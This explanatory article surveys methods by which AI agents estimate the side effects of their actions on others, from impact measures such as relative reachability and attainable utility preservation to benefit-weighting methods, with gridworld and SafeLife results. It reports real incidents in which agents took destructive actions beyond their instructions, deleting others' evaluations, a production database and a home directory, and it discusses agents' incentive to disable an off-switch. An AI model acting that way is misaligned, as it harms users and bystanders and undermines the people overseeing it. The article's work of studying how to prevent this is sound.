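# How AI agents estimate the effects of their planned actions on others

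## The problem and the steps of a solution

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Those actions can also affect people and other programs that have no part in the goal. For example, an agent told to free disk space on a shared server can do so by deleting files that another team still needs. The instruction was only about disk space, so by that measure the agent has succeeded.

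One response is to have the agent estimate how each action it could take would affect others, and use that estimate in choosing what to do. Researchers have tried this with robots, with simulated agents in small grid worlds and, more recently, with language-model agents. In a language-model agent, a large language model reads a request, picks a tool such as a file command or an email client, reads the result and picks again until it judges the task finished. The *acting agent* is the AI system choosing what to do. An *affected party* is any person, AI agent or other being, except the acting agent, whose situation an action changes. A *side effect* is a change, good or bad, that the acting agent causes but was not asked to make.

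Something close to the shared-server case has already happened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a safety report on one of the company's models from April 2026, describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation running on a server. The model ended all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Later that month, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider. The deletion also harmed people who had never dealt with the agent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary,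 lists lost reservations and customer records.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems. Of these reports, 39% involve deletion and 42% involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. People write reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unauthorised changes, using a benchmark of 201 office tasks in email, calendar and ticket systems, all with harmless requests. Eleven models attempted each task once, and 15.2% of the runs included a change that the request had not authorised. Among runs that met the goal, the share was 12.8%, but this includes runs on ambiguous requests, where the agent ought to ask before acting and the benchmark counts the goal as met by default. On the 156 unambiguous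 tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark measures breaches of permission, not harm, and some of the unauthorised changes may have bothered nobody.

The rate of unauthorised changes was about 21 or 22% when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, compared with 9.4% for isolated targets. Newer models are not necessarily better. In its own tests of agentic coding, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

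### Why the agent is indifferent to anyone the task omits

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the present state and action are known, and a *reward*, which is a number the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone and not on anything earlier. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a policy $\pi$:

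$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *world model* is a component that predicts the next state from a given state and action. An agent with a world model can compare actions before taking any of them by adding each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it expects next. A *forecast* is the world model's prediction of an action's effects, made before the agent acts.

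Now suppose the reward on the shared server depends only on free space, and the agent could clear the same amount of room by deleting either its own team's old logs or the other team's files. The two resulting states have the same reward, and if they offer the same prospects for freeing space later, they also have the same value. If deleting the other team's files is slightly quicker, and finishing sooner increases the expected reward at all, the policy with the highest expected reward deletes them. A better world model would not help, because the other team's loss would not affect the calculation even if the agent predicted it in every detail.

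In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this argument with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room and finds a vase in its path. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the others, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. A penalty for breaking the vase would protect only the vase, and nobody can list everything else the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for such failures, also objects that explicit constraints are laborious to write and brittle.

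Their alternative was to discourage side effects in general, on the grounds that the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so an unplanned change is more likely to hurt than to help. This is often right on a server, where people put many of the files there for a reason. But it is a claim about averages, and it is weakest for something like a directory of temporary junk, where an agent told to free space ought to start.

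Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harms that fall on people outside a decision. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. Designers ultimately want an agent that understands the other agents around it, including humans, and does not harm their interests.

The amount of change an agent causes is a poor proxy for harm. Deleting a thousand abandoned files changes a lot and harms no one, while sending a stored password to an outsider may change nothing on the disk but does permanent damage. Secret leaks of that kind make up 17% of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. An estimate therefore has to account for who is affected and how much they mind. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems were far from having a model of other agents rich enough to do this in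 general.

An agent can do harm through ignorance as well as indifference. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that has been carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. It drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement, because its model includes no penalty for splashing and this is the best way to keep the journey short. They add that an agent can see an effect without recognising it as bad. For example, a robot may register that it has scratched a wall but have no information that anyone objects to scratches. Similarly, giving weight to the other team's interests would not help the agent on the server if it could not tell that the files were theirs.

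An access rule that bars the agent from other teams' folders would prevent the problem on the server without any forecast. Where such a rule fits, it takes less work and is more dependable than any prediction. It does not always fit, because agents need files outside their own project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that programs read the user's configuration files, and package managers write to directories that the whole machine uses. In a folder that several teams share, a rule about folders also can't separate a file someone needs from one that everyone has forgotten. The case for estimating effects is strongest in these situations, where the agent must be able to do damage in order to be useful.

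### Six steps from proposal to check

An agent that takes others into account in this way has six things to do. On the shared server they look like this.

1. Propose actions. The agent drafts several ways to free space, such as deleting the largest files, compressing old logs or moving data to another disk. It cannot pick an option it never drafted, so a short list can settle the matter before any forecasting starts.
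2. Predict results. For each option the world model forecasts the state of the server afterwards, including what happens to programs that read the missing files.
3. Compare with a baseline. The *baseline* is the state of the world with which the agent compares a result, for instance the server as it would have been had the agent done nothing.
4. Value the difference for each affected party. The same missing folder may cost one team a week of work and another team nothing.
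5. Decide. The agent sets the estimated effects against progress on the task and then acts, changes its plan, asks someone or stops.
6. Check the judgement. A person, a second model or the agent itself examines whether the assessment was sound.

Real systems often skip some of these steps. Methods that penalise any departure from a baseline skip the fourth. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that baselines such as the starting state ignore human preferences and may lead the agent to avoid every side effect, wanted or not. A fixed rule that blocks certain commands goes almost directly from the first step to the fifth.

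Separating the steps is useful because each can fail while the others work. The car at the puddle fails at prediction if its model leaves out the splash, and at valuation if its model includes the splash but leaves out the pedestrians' dislike of it. An agent can also predict the effects well and still make a bad decision. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of the model's internal workings indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. If that interpretation is right, more information about consequences would not have prevented those actions.

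Sometimes an agent cannot reach its goal without side effects on others. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, every road to a car's destination has puddles, so the car must either splash someone or stay at home. How far it should depart from its best route depends on how much splashing people will tolerate. The people concerned, or whoever sets the agent's objective, must set that limit, because the agent cannot determine it by predicting the effects of its actions.

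The check can also fail by covering less than the agent goes on to do. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who asked for a script to clean up after his agents. The model tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, and the test correctly identified his home directory as one. The model then cleaned up after the test with a command that nothing had assessed. The command reused the same variable name and deleted the home directory.

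### Environmental assessment and machine ethics

The idea of estimating effects on others before acting is older than AI agents. Since the United States enacted the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, governments have required developers or public bodies to assess how a dam, mine or pipeline would affect its surroundings before anyone approves it. More than 180 countries now use some form of environmental impact assessment. Assessors predict a proposal's good and bad effects and compare it with alternatives, including doing nothing. The public can usually comment, and courts can often review whether the authority followed the procedure. The law generally allows an authority to approve a damaging project if it has taken the damage into account and justified its decision. After construction, auditors sometimes compare the predicted effects with the actual ones.

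An agent's designer can adopt several of these habits, including forecasting effects before committing to a plan, treating inaction as one of the options, and checking later whether the forecasts were right. The most important habit is probably outside review. A developer who wants to build has a reason to conclude that the effects are small, so someone else makes the final judgment. A similar worry arises when a model grades its own plan.

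Environmental law can also limit protection to a list. Under Australia's federal act, the environment minister can intervene only if a project has a significant impact on one of nine listed matters, such as wetlands of international importance or threatened species, whatever else the project may harm. The limit exists because the constitution divides powers between the states and the federal government, but its effect resembles that of giving a robot a penalty for vases and none for sockets. Environmental review is much slower than an agent, however. The review of one Canadian pipeline had a timetable of eighteen months, while the agent at PocketOS finished in nine seconds. Any review of an agent's routine actions therefore has to be automatic, or people have to review only the few that look dangerous.

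The other field this work grew out of is machine ethics, the attempt to build moral behaviour into machines. The term goes back to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop, and researchers held a first symposium on the subject in 2005. James Moor, a philosopher of computing, distinguished two kinds of ethical agent. An *implicit* ethical agent avoids bad outcomes because its designers have built in a safeguard. An *explicit* ethical agent works out for itself what would be right in the situation. A disk-cleaning program that cannot open other teams' folders is implicit, and one that works out how a deletion would harm the other team is at least partly explicit.

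Machine ethics made moral considerations part of how a machine chooses its actions, where they are weighed against the task, rather than leaving them only to rules that designers apply from outside. Its early results were narrow. Work published in 2007 showed that a machine could, in at least one limited domain, derive an ethical principle from examples of people's moral judgements and use it to guide its actions. But a machine needs facts to apply even a sound principle. "Do not destroy what others rely on" cannot guide the disk cleaner until something predicts which files others rely on. Environmental assessment has the opposite problem, because it produces the facts but leaves the authority free to disregard them.

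### Estimating effects is not negotiating

A large body of research on agents that work together is easy to confuse with the present subject. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe cooperative multi-agent systems, in which designers look for a *joint policy*, a plan for all the agents at once. The designers consider how each agent's intended effects influence the others because this improves the performance of the whole system. In Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, an approach Amodei and colleagues discuss, an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. Negotiation also requires a counterpart who can refuse.

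Estimating effects requires none of this. The acting agent makes the estimate alone, and the affected party may be asleep, unaware that the agent exists, or unable to reply. PocketOS's customers could not have bargained with a coding agent, and a pedestrian cannot bargain with a passing car. The method's main attraction is that it gives some protection to parties who have no say in the decision. Its main weakness is that the agent has to guess what the affected party knows, such as whether the other team on the server needs the files.

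The two activities overlap at one point, because asking is itself an action the agent can propose. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones, since a phone probably belongs to someone. The robot could ask the staff whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every wrapper. An agent on a shared server faces the same problem with thousands of old files. It needs some estimate of the possible loss to decide which files to ask the other team about.

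## Measuring impact against a baseline

One way to estimate such a loss is to ignore who might suffer it. The designer picks a baseline, measures how far the agent has moved the world from it, and makes the agent pay for the distance. An *impact measure* is a number for that distance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

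$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state at the same moment. The deviation $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much the deviation counts against the task reward.

An agent's deviation from the baseline includes changes that its task requires, so the penalty on deviation must be weighted to discourage side effects while still allowing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks a vase to shorten its walk with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty is larger than the gain from the shorter walk but smaller than the reward for the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large its reward. However, a weighted penalty can allow a great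 deal of damage if the reward for the task is large enough.

### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began work. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) added the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the most recent step.

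Suppose a colleague deletes some files while the disk-cleaning agent is running. The starting state still contains those files, so the agent pays for their absence. Both inaction baselines lack them, so it pays nothing. (*Counterfactual harm* also relies on a default action, but it compares how well off a party is, where an impact measure compares states of the world.)

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in a grid-based sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along a conveyor belt after every action the agent takes, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. In a related level, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking the vase off.

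A simplified version of both levels, with illustrative numbers, shows the incentives. An episode lasts ten steps, and later rewards count in full. The object reaches the end of the belt at step 5, the reward for the task is 50, and the weight is 5. The dish is either uneaten or eaten, and the vase is either whole or broken. The deviation is 1 at each step where the object's condition differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise.

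The first baseline is the starting state, in which the dish is uneaten. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the person eats it at step 5, and the agent is penalized 5 on each of the six steps from then on, which leaves it with 20. If the agent takes the dish away, it incurs no penalty and keeps all 50. The penalty thus gives the agent a reason to stop something it had no part in, a problem researchers call *interference*.

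The inaction baseline removes that reason. The person would have eaten the dish if the agent had never acted, so leaving it alone now earns 50 and taking it earns 20. But the same baseline gives the agent a bad incentive with the vase, which would have broken at step 5 without the agent. An agent that rescues the vase and keeps it safe is penalized for the six steps on which the vase is whole but would otherwise be broken, and ends with 20. If the agent instead rescues the vase, collects the 50, and puts the vase back on the belt, and the vase then breaks at step 7, the agent is penalized only for steps 5 and 6 and ends with 40. Undoing a useful result to bring the world back to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

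The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once. A comparison made immediately after the action would miss delayed damage, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still whole. The agent therefore simulates doing nothing from both its present state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. Each simulation is called an *inaction rollout*. In the example, taking the dish, rescuing the vase and putting the vase back each incur a penalty of 5, because each action changes the object's eventual condition.

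| Baseline | Leaves the dish | Takes the dish | Rescues the vase and keeps it safe | Rescues the vase and puts it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 20 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Inaction | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

Only the stepwise baseline favours the better behaviour in both levels, and experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this. They scored agents from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility, two measures explained below, scored 0 with the sushi when the baseline was the starting state. Agents penalised using the discounted form of relative reachability also scored 0 with the vase when the baseline was inaction. In these cases, agents behaved worse with the safety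 penalty than without it.

The stepwise baseline also fails in some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. The wind will knock over and break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because the vase would be whole if the agent had stayed at home.

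Whether an agent should undo its own effect depends on whether that effect was part of the task, which is why undoing is wrong in the conveyor belt example and right in the door example. No baseline contains that information, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make the distinction. If the designer rewards the agent for states in which the vase is whole, rather than for rescuing it, the agent no longer has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

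Doing nothing can also be a bad default. In an example from the 2018 paper, a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a car that compares its actions with inaction is not penalized for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better default, but designers would then need a suitable default for every kind of task. Similarly, stopping may be the most harmful thing an agent could do when it is halfway through moving a database.

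### Relative reachability

A designer also has to choose the deviation $d$. One obvious choice, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, works poorly because it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Once the agent has broken one vase, breaking more would not increase its penalty.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

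$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ with policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Call the present state $x$, the baseline state $b$ and the number of states $n$. The deviation is the loss of reachability, compared with the baseline, averaged over every state $y$:

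$$d(x;b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}$$

A room with two vases has four states: both vases whole, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. An agent that has touched nothing can reach all four. Once it has broken the left vase, it can reach only its current state and the state with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the deviation without discounting is 1/2. If it breaks the right vase as well, it has lost three and the deviation rises to 3/4, so the agent is now penalized for breaking the second vase too.

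In a level where the agent must push a box out of its way, either into a corner where it gets permanently stuck or to one side, the simpler measure scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability scored close to optimal. But computing relative reachability exactly requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other state, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld.

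### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency*, replaces the full list of states with a modest number of auxiliary goals. The agent never pursues these goals. They serve only as gauges of what it could still do if someone gave it a different job. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

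$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, so the baseline is stepwise inaction. The denominator puts the penalty on a common scale, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, the reward it could expect falls for every auxiliary goal that needs the machine, so the penalty is high.

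Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind: if the operators are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost any goal compared with doing nothing, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for improvements that people would welcome.

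The scale gives $\lambda$ a definite meaning in these gridworlds, where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals after that, so the fraction equals 1 and the net reward for finishing is $1-\lambda$, or 0.33 at the default $\lambda$ of 0.67. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### The future-task method

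The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues begins from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want something else from the same environment later. It pays the agent a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks:

$$r_{\mathrm{aux}}(s_T)=\beta\,D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s_T),\qquad V_i^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach one particular state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from $s$. The probability of task $i$ is $F(i)$, which the paper makes equal for all states. The factor $D$ is 1 when the present task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then.

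In this form the method causes interference. A simplified sushi belt has two states, dish uneaten and dish eaten, and an eaten dish cannot be restored. Krakovna and colleagues show that in an environment with this structure, the agent gains by keeping the dish uneaten whenever $F(\text{uneaten})>(1-\gamma)F(\text{eaten})$. With $\gamma=0.99$, it lets the dish be eaten only if the eaten state is at least a hundred times as likely to be the future goal as the uneaten state.

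Their remedy is a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent imagines a reference agent that has followed this policy since the start and has arrived at state $s'$. Both then set out for the same future goal, and the agent collects the bonus only when both have arrived:

$$V_i^*(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

The reference agent does nothing, and the person eats the dish. The reference agent can then never complete a task that needs the dish uneaten, so such tasks give the acting agent no reward whatever it does, and it gets no bonus for taking the dish.

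For deterministic environments, where each action has exactly one possible result, Krakovna and colleagues prove that this version never rewards interference. The slower of the two agents needs at least as many steps as the reference agent, so each term $\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),N_i(s'))}$ is at most $\gamma^{N_i(s')}$, which is what the agent would receive by following the baseline policy. Summed over all tasks and steps, these terms never give a policy a higher total bonus than the baseline policy. In deterministic environments, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, including the incentive to offset, which Krakovna and colleagues accept because of the door example.

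The proof does not cover environments that involve chance, and people are a large source of chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine someone who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not intervene on those occasions, and it should not break the vase itself on the others. To do both, it must compare its effects with what the visitor was going to do on that particular occasion, not with an average over possible visits. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do this outside a simulator.

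### Results in gridworlds and in SafeLife

*Conservative Agency* reports tests in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, returning a rescued vase to its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that used attainable utility preservation, with a perfect model of each level and nine steps of look-ahead, achieved the best outcome in all five. An ordinary learning agent failed the crate, pacing person and off-switch tests.

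The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. The version with the starting-state baseline failed the off-switch and pallet levels, the version with the inaction baseline failed the vase level, and the version that counted only losses failed the off-switch level. Relative reachability, which in this comparison used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, failed the off-switch and vase levels. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used their design choices, which suggests that those choices mattered more than the use of auxiliary goals.

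The future-task method also did well on small levels. With the exact version, the agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline policy and in none with one. The exact version also caused no side effects in levels with a vase, a box, or two boxes and two coins. A reward for reversibility alone worked only for the vase, because the other tasks require an irreversible step, after which the agent loses no further reward by causing side effects. The exact version ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins, but a neural-network approximation reduced side effects on that level from 3 per episode to 1.04. On the sushi level, the approximation interfered 0.05 times per episode when it used the baseline policy and 0.64 times when it didn't.

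According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), some reviewers were at first concerned about the paper's simple rewards, determinism and restriction to gridworlds, but the authors' response satisfied them.

SafeLife was a harder test than the gridworlds, with billions of states instead of dozens. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced it as a family of computer-generated levels with simple physics and complex behaviour. The levels build on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The paper found that ordinary trained agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

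Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents to create or remove certain cells near green patterns that the task reward ignored. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where those cells would have been without the agent. For attainable utility preservation, the agent first collected images of the levels during 100,000 steps of random exploration. A network then learned to compress each image into one number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The comparison below is with an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

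| Task | Side effects relative to the agent without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | 27.8% | higher |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

These reductions are large for a goal that nobody chose for its relevance, though they vary a lot between tasks. A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the starting state, produced fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in the second and fourth tasks. Almost nothing in those levels changes without the agent, so this penalty measures nearly the same thing as the side-effect score. However, agents with this penalty earned less reward, and in the third task, where cells appear by themselves, they usually earned none and wandered erratically.

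Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on their training levels. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, although every version of attainable utility preservation still did better than the agent without a penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers because they had found the opposite in gridworlds. A large enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

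### Successors for language-model agents

An agent that works with email and databases has no table of states, and nobody can compute its exact prospects for a random goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation and let other models supply the numbers. Each of several *overseers* scores every action the agent proposes, and the penalty is

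$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of its own utility minus $\lambda\Delta$.

The system also adjusts the weight after each action, by the rule $\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$. Here $\ell_t$ is the harm the last action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm the operator will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises when the harm exceeds $\alpha$ and falls when it is below $\alpha$. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average harm is at most $\alpha$, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof assumes that the default action never does harm and that the system learns how much harm each action did, though it allows for some noise and delay. They acknowledge that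 a limit on average harm does not rule out a rare catastrophe.

They tested the method on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five smaller models scored its options for concerns such as harm and honesty. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty and 12.7%, 10.9% and 6.2% with targets of 15%, 10% and 5%. The average game reward was 54.0 without a penalty and 55.5, 49.0 and 39.5 with these targets, so only the strictest target reduced the reward substantially.

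A language model counted the violations in this test. The games offer no way to do nothing, so the default was the option with the fewest counted violations. A designer who has such a count could put it into the agent's reward directly, so the test is weak evidence about settings where nobody has one. The overseers' scores are moral judgements too. The method uses the formula of attainable utility preservation but relies on values, which the formula was meant to do without.

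POLAR, a guard by Kang and colleagues from 2026, uses a simpler reversibility test. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes it as blocking tool calls whose actions are hard to reverse. It does not weigh reversibility against the value of the task.

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, which introduced the office-task benchmark in the previous section, compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to move a review to 11am, the new time is authorised, but unsolicited invitations to outside partners are not. An inaction baseline would count both as deviations and rely on the weight to distinguish them. The set of authorised changes separates them exactly, but someone has to write it for each task, and the benchmark uses it only to evaluate agents afterwards.

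### Whether the agent's options can stand for other people's interests

The original measures appeal mainly because they seem to need no model of human values. Turner and colleagues argued in 2019 that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody can say what that is. As evidence, they found that five random goals were enough to avoid side effects. They reasoned that if an agent's prospects for different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects". The SafeLife result with a single goal also supports their argument.

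Impact measures still depend on human preferences in other ways. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each level and each measure, and kept the value that scored best on a hidden function representing what the designer really wanted. A designer who doesn't have that function cannot tune the weight this way. The future-task paper avoids this problem by using the highest weight at which the agent still completes its task, but the designer must still choose the default action and a description of the world's states.

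Counting all states equally is also a value judgement, and an implausible one. Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018 that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and proposed learning weights from human feedback. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed something similar for the probabilities of future tasks. Either change would probably make the measures more accurate, and would also turn them into partial models of human values.

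The more serious objection is that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own future options rather than those of others. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks might learn and preserve care for others, makes this point.

Suppose the agent frees space on the shared server by moving the other team's files to a disk that only it can open. It could move them back in one step, so it can still reach almost every state it could reach before, and its prospects for other goals hardly change. The penalty is therefore small, even though the team has lost its files. Temporary harm also gets a small penalty. A pedestrian soaked by a passing car is dry again within hours, and the splash doesn't limit what the car can do later. Conversely, the agent gets a large penalty for permanently deleting files that everyone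 has abandoned, because it can no longer reach any state that contains them.

The proxy works best when damage is the same for everyone, as with a broken vase. Most published tests involve this kind of damage. In the gridworld with the pacing person, bumping into the person removes them from the grid, so the agent treats them as another thing it cannot put back. The SafeLife study states that it neither assumes nor models another agent. These results are good evidence that the measures discourage irreversible damage, but they provide almost no evidence about parties whose abilities or wishes differ from the agent's. Later experiments in a simulated kitchen examine such cases directly.

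An own-ability measure is still a reasonable fallback for an agent that knows nothing about the people around it. If the agent cannot tell whose files it has found, the measure gives it a reason to compress them before deleting them, but not to leave them where their owners can open them. To see a reason for that, the agent would have to work out what the other team could still do after the move, given that team's permissions and purposes.

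## Estimating what an outcome is worth to other agents

An agent can estimate how much an action would harm someone else by using that party's value function as well as its own. With the other team's value function, the disk-cleaning agent could see that moving their folder would make them lose a week of work. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2022) turned this idea into a method for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards.

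In their deliberately simple setting, only the acting agent learns. The others, who may be people, follow fixed policies and start acting in the same environment only after the acting agent has finished. The acting agent cannot control them or reward them for cooperating, which the researchers consider realistic when humans are involved.

### Scoring the final state

The acting agent doesn't know exactly what the others want. The designer therefore gives it a finite set of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each function $V$. Each function may belong to a different person, or all of them may be guesses about a single person, or one function may combine the interests of a whole group. The agent's reward then becomes

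$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not final}\\[2pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is final}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's own task, and $F(s')$ scores the state $s'$ that the agent leaves for the others. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are called *caring coefficients*. If $\alpha_2$ is 0, the agent ignores the other agents, and if $\alpha_1$ is 0, it ignores its own reward.

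Alamdari and colleagues give three rules for $F$, where $s_0$ is the starting state:

- Expected value: $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$
- Worst case: $\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$
- Losses only: $\sum_V P(V)\,\min\{V(s'),V(s_0)\}$

The rules can favour different actions. Suppose that three teams, A, B and C, are equally likely to be the next to need a folder on the shared server, and the agent has to decide where to leave it. With illustrative values for each team:

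| Where the folder ends up | A | B | C | Expected value | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was at the start | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| On a fast disk that C cannot open | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5.3 |
| On a slow disk that suits all three equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

An agent using the expected-value rule picks the fast disk, even though this harms C. With the worst-case rule, it picks the slow disk, which is worse for A and B. With the losses-only rule, it leaves the folder alone because improvements don't count.

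The same pattern appeared in a test with six agents who enter a grid at different doors and all want to play with one doll. With the expected-value rule, the acting agent's best policy was to leave the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case rule, it was to leave the doll where the furthest agent's walk was as short as possible. With the losses-only rule, the agent left the doll where it had found it, since moving it would have hurt agent 6.

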